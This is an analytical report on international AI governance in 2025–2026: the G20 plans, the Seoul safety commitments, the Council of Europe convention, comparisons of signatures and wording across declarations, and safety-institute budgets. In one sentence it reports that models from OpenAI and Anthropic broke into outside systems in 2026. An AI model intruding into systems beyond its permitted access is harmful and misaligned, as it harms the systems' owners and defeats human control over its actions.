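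Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and that he would seek a single set of global principles and standards. Britain still had this plan after the Paris meeting in November, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). At home, it has mostly relied on existing regulators. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They thought Britain lacked the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the AI industry, so it had to rely on persuasion.

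The G20 already has AI principles, based on the OECD's, so Burnham would add most by getting agreement on standards. Members might agree on how to define a serious incident or how to report a test. They are much less likely to agree on binding limits, because the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and Argentina as well as Turkey and the EU.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, takes the position furthest from the EU's. He told the General Assembly that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He pairs a promise not to regulate AI in advance with tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents.

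Waiting for evidence of harm can be sensible if the harm is small and the victim can get compensation. A company that knows it will have to pay for damage also has a good reason to be careful, even without detailed rules. But if limited liability means that it pays less, Milei would weaken the main protection left when a government chooses not to regulate in advance. Other governments that prefer light regulation have kept more of a role for oversight. India's guidelines started with voluntary measures but left room for compulsory ones, and the White House Accord includes outside audits.

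### Do voluntary promises fail under competition?

The case for a treaty starts from competition between developers. A company that spends months on safety testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Each company therefore has a reason to weaken its promises, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. A rule that applies to every company, with a penalty for breaking it, would remove that reason.

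The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are a good test of this argument. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company itself would consider the risks intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

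Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four joined later. Twelve of the twenty, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

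Most companies kept the promise to publish, including those competing hardest at the frontier. This counts against the claim that voluntary promises always fail under competition. The companies that published nothing were mostly smaller or further behind. They may have feared losing more ground, or lacked staff or interest.

The gaps still matter because some of these companies are not far behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for example, is only months behind the best closed models at hacking. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. If Mistral sells a model that falls under the EU's rules on systemic risk, it will have to assess and reduce those risks whether or not it keeps its Seoul promise.

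Publishing a document is also the easiest promise to keep and to check. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to judge, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, broke into outside systems in 2026, and the commitments gave nobody the authority to decide whether this had crossed a threshold. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported, and events since then have supported his view.

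A treaty would solve the problem of competition only if the main competitors joined it. The Council of Europe convention would not do this even if it entered into force, because China has not signed it and the United States has not ratified it. It also sets no limits on the capabilities of frontier models. A law in a large market such as Europe partly solves the problem, because every developer that wants customers there faces the same rules, but it cannot stop companies from racing each other inside their own laboratories.

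### Are treaties too slow and too small?

Supporters of soft commitments argue that participation matters more than legal force. A promise that nearly every country accepts can spread common terms and habits, while a strict treaty may include only governments that would have behaved well anyway. The convention's record gives this some support. Of the ten non-European countries that helped negotiate it, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, and Argentina is among those that have not. No African country has signed, and neither has India. The New Delhi Declaration, which is not binding, attracted 89 countries within days.

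Whether wide participation matters more than legal force depends on what the commitment is for. If governments want a common form for reporting incidents, a hundred voluntary users are better than ten legally bound ones. If they want companies to hold back a profitable model, a hundred signatures on a voluntary text will achieve little unless the few governments with frontier developers enforce it. The convention was meant to combine wide participation with legal force, so it gives governments a choice of measures for private companies and exempts national security. Those concessions may have helped win signatures and the EU's ratification, but no individual country has ratified the convention yet.

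The other argument for soft commitments is speed. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and the convention still needs four more ratifications. By contrast, many of the Seoul signatories published their frameworks within nine months. The EU also struggled to keep up. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Parliament and the member states had to add one, and the rules for high-risk systems then had to wait for standards.

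The convention is "technology-neutral". It regulates the effects of AI on people's rights and leaves out technical details that would soon be out of date. This should help the convention last, but it also means the text offers little guidance on how to test a frontier model or when to shut one down.

Treaties can be precise and quick to change if governments separate the basic duties from the technical rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without ratifying it again. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to report serious incidents and give inspectors access, while a technical body updated the tests every few months. The EU does something like this with its AI Act and code of practice. This arrangement would be harder between governments that distrust one another, because each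 would worry about what the technical body might add later.

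## Comparing the positions by signature, wording and conduct

Governments tend to summarise their own positions favourably. A reader can check these summaries against the texts a government has signed, the wording of those texts and what the government did afterwards.

### Who signed which text

Four political texts are worth comparing: the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026 and the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

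The full title of the 2025 text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Lele and Pradhan report that sixty countries signed it, including Canada, China, France and India, but they confuse the statement with a separate pledge on AI at work from the same summit.

| Government | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | September Call, 2026 (launch list) | Paris Declaration, 2026 (Dutch list) |
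|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United States | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | About 60 countries | 89 countries and two organisations | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine countries and nine companies |

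Of these eight governments, only Canada signed all four texts. All eight signed the New Delhi Declaration, so readers can learn almost nothing from those signatures about how the governments differ. India and China signed the same texts, although India seeks American frontier models for its cyber defence and China objects to American control over such technology.

The launch list of the September Call, which Finland's president published, has 22 names, including those of the president and Finland's prime minister. The 20 countries on it are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, and by 8 October Norway's prime minister spoke of more than 30.

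The list of signatories to the November text also grew, and the published copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands published a list that also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. However, the Dutch list omits one of the ten companies on the Canadian list, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Any count of signatories to this text therefore needs to be cited with the date and the government that published the list.

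Five of the nine states on the Dutch list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the Call at its launch. The overlap may be larger, since any of the other four (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) could have been among the ten or more countries that joined the Call by October. Fifteen of the Call's first 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, are missing from the Paris list. They are unlikely to have found the Paris text too strict, because they had already signed the Call, which is more demanding on testing before release.

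India, the United States and China are not on any of these lists. If any of them had joined the Call later, Norway and Finland would have had good reason to announce it.

### What a missing signature can show

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, but apparently for different reasons, which a table of signatures would not show. According to Lele and Pradhan, Britain thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. The American government gave no official explanation, but Lele and Pradhan infer from Vice President JD Vance's remarks at the summit that it wanted an approach friendlier to industry and worried that excessive regulation would stifle innovation.

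Lele and Pradhan also suggest that Britain may not have wanted to antagonise the United States. Later events give this some support. A year later Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is voluntary and hardly stronger on national security, and this time the United States signed too. But in November 2026 Britain, by then under a different prime minister, signed the Paris Declaration without the United States.

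France did not sign the Call in September, but its absence soon became a misleading sign of its position. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Call to strengthen control of AI) warned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle. France's minister for AI had not commented at the time. Two days after the launch, France held the Security Council meeting on frontier AI, and in November it hosted the meeting whose participants welcomed the Call by name. France may have preferred to lead with a text of its own.

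China's absence is harder to interpret. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. The Call asks UN members to explore such oversight, so China's preference for the UN cannot explain why it did not join. It may have objected to compulsory testing or to inspections, or it may not have wanted to join a European initiative two months after founding its own organisation in Shanghai.

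Some governments never get the chance to sign. Ten countries and the EU backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). India was not one of them, but it announced an AI safety institute eight months later. The United States backed the statement under President Biden, but within nine months a new administration had refused to sign the Paris statement. A signature is therefore evidence about the government in office at the time, and becomes weaker evidence after an election.

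A missing signature is good evidence of disagreement only if the government had a chance to sign and gave a reason for refusing. Britain met both conditions in 2025. Even then, a government's public reason may not be the deciding one.

### Coding the wording

Researchers compare texts by coding them, which means applying the same written rules to each. In the table below, a subject counts as a "commitment" if signatories promise to act on it themselves, a "request" if they ask others to act, and an "aim" if they endorse a goal without saying who will pursue it. The entries for New Delhi are based on the subjects of its seven pillars.

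| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | September Call, 2026 | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | Aim: AI must remain under human control | Commitment: a shared risk framework and shutdown mechanisms |
| Pre-deployment testing | Absent | Absent | Request to companies | No separate duty |
| Access | Aim: smaller digital divides | Aim: the subject of two pillars | Request to governments: expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Aim: AI "widely available to all" |
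| Human rights | Aim: AI based on human rights | Not a pillar | Absent, apart from a reference to international law | Absent |
| Enforcement | Absent | Absent | Request: UN members explore verification | Commitment to follow national standards, without penalties |

The two summit texts, which attracted the most countries, cover access but not loss of control. The two texts from autumn 2026 cover loss of control but never mention human rights, and neither addresses problems such as a biased welfare system. Their signatories may still care about rights. The president of the European Commission signed the Call, and the EU bases much of its own AI law on fundamental rights. The Call's reference to international law also includes human rights law, although a company would have to work out for itself what that requires.

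Eighty-nine countries signed in New Delhi and nine in Paris. India invited governments from all over the world to a summit that lasted most of a week, while France brought together about 50 people, including company heads and researchers, for one day. The invitations alone would have produced a large difference, so the totals aren't good evidence that governments stop signing as the promises get stricter.

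Counting words works badly on short diplomatic texts, although it would be quicker than coding. The word "access" appears four times in the Call, referring once each to AI systems that broke into computers, the benefits of AI, evaluators who need to examine a model, and scientific expertise for every region. A word count would make the Call look like a text about access for developing countries, which is only a small part of it.

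The choice of verb also affects what a declaration commits developers to. In the Paris Declaration, developers "recognize the importance" of monitoring models for new capabilities in real time and testing them rigorously in-house, but they promise only to work on "a clear governance structure" with independent oversight. A company working on that structure could therefore neglect the monitoring without breaking a promise.

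A comparison of wording can depend on which copy of a statement is used. In the versions from the Élysée and the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada published the same sentence without "verification", perhaps from an earlier draft. A reader with only the Canadian copy could conclude that the signatories had ignored verification.

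Another coder could also apply the same rules differently. The Paris signatories promised to follow safety standards throughout a model's life, which includes the time before release, so some coders would count this as pre-deployment testing. Researchers usually deal with this by having two people code each text separately and reporting how often they agreed.

Iluobe and Selvan's July 2026 study of African policy applies this method on a larger scale. Of the nine countries and one regional body with safety ratings for both speeches and strategies, four rate lower in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa rates higher. The speeches those four give at international meetings therefore understate the attention they give to safety in their strategies. A plausible reason is that ministers go abroad to ask for investment and technology, while officials write the strategies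 for regulators at home.

The EJIL: Talk! study of Global Dialogue statements covers only speeches from one meeting, where many countries had just a few minutes to speak, so it may understate governments' attention to human rights in the same way.

### Do governments keep their promises?

The best-known scores for keeping summit promises come from the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, both based at the University of Toronto. Their analysts select some of the commitments from each summit and look for evidence of what every member did before the next one. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The analysts then average the scores and convert the average to a percentage:

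percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

Suppose that six of the G7's eight members, counting the EU, comply fully with a promise on AI (scoring 1 each) and the other two comply partly (scoring 0 each). The average is 0.75, which converts to 87.5%. The conversion can make governments look more compliant than they are. If all eight comply only partly, the average is 0 but the percentage is still 50%.

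The score also depends on how hard the promise was to keep, so ambitious governments can score worse than cautious ones. In June 2026 the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers to "further discuss" the newest models. The ministers could earn a perfect score by holding a meeting, while a government that promised compulsory testing and got a law halfway through parliament would receive 0.

Compliance scores also don't show whether a government acted because of the summit. The EU would have carried on with its AI Act without any G7 statement, but the Act can count as compliance with one. The analysts who assign the scores rely largely on what governments publish about themselves. The scores are most useful for comparing members on the same commitment, where the promise is equally easy for everyone. They are a poor basis for saying that the G7 does better on AI than the G20, because the two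 groups promise different things.

Governments find it harder to exaggerate what they spend on testing and what they allow their testers to do. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, so they show governments' priorities before the incidents of 2026.

| Body | Resources | What it can require of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff | Nothing, as access is voluntary |
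| American centre, now called CAISSI | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Nothing, as access is voluntary |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Nothing |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Part of 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) over five years | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, not all of whom work on safety | Information, access to models, safeguards and withdrawal from the market, backed by fines |

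India's figure covers all the IndiaAI Mission's work on safe and trusted AI and is about 0.2% of the mission's budget. Most of the rest was for computing power, start-ups and research. Lower salaries in India and help from universities make the money go further, but not by enough to explain the difference. The budget therefore supports the claim by some Indian experts that the country lacks an independent body able to test AI on the scale it needs.

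The American figure of $10 million is misleading in a different way, because it understates what the government can do. The centre can borrow experts from the rest of its standards agency and works with the intelligence agencies. The government's strongest power over developers also lies outside the centre, in its export controls.

Britain relies on companies' goodwill, while the EU relies on legal powers it has had only since August 2026, so neither arrangement is clearly better yet.

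These comparisons sometimes contradict the signatures. Britain refused the Paris statement in 2025 and was missing from the Call's launch list, but it pays for the best-funded institute in the table. The Netherlands signed both texts in autumn 2026. Four days before the Call's launch, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed creating a Dutch AI safety institute. The Netherlands was thus asking companies to accept independent testing while it was still considering how to build its own testing capacity. This isn't dishonest, since a government may sign because it has seen a gap. But a government's testing capacity is a better guide than its signatures to how well it understands frontier models.

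### Blocs or industry

Membership of a bloc predicts very little about who signed the September Call. At its launch, the president of the European Commission had signed, but only eight of the EU's 27 members had. Two of the seven G7 countries (Canada and Germany) and two of the eleven BRICS countries (South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) had also signed. The exception was the Nordic and Baltic group, where six of the eight countries signed, all except Sweden and Lithuania. This high share is probably largely because Norway and Finland organised the Call.

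A country's place in the AI industry is a better guide to whether it signed. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, did not sign. Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, and Le Monde Informatique also listed South Korea among the absent. All of these countries have large AI industries or want to build them. Most signatories mainly use models that others develop, so compulsory testing would cost their own companies little. Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates fit this pattern less well because they have AI developers or big ambitions of their own.

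Industry explains less well who signed the Paris Declaration. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed it, and each has at least one AI company on the Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories: Synthesia, Mistral, Sakana AI and Cohere. Governments may find it easier to sign a text that their own companies have accepted. But the German company Black Forest Labs, the Italian company Domyn and the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed when their governments did not. Who was invited may again explain part of this, although Stanciuc reported that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, so the United States had the opportunity to sign.

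Bloc membership better predicts countries' positions on access and development. The G77 and China ask for computing power, data and skills in every joint statement, and many members repeat the request when they speak individually. This is partly because members agree on these demands before they discuss anything else. It is also because most of them are in a similar economic position, so the explanations based on bloc and on industry overlap.

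Neither shared alliances and memberships nor domestic industry fully explains the positions in the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected in September 2026. Turkey and South Korea are both American allies and members of the G20 and the OECD, but Turkey's president asked for a UN convention, while South Korea's president proposed a hub to spread the benefits of AI. Industry could explain this difference, since South Korea makes advanced chips and has its own AI developers, so it has more to lose from a strict treaty. But Pakistan, which has no frontier developer to protect, was also wary of slowing frontier AI down because it fears never catching up.
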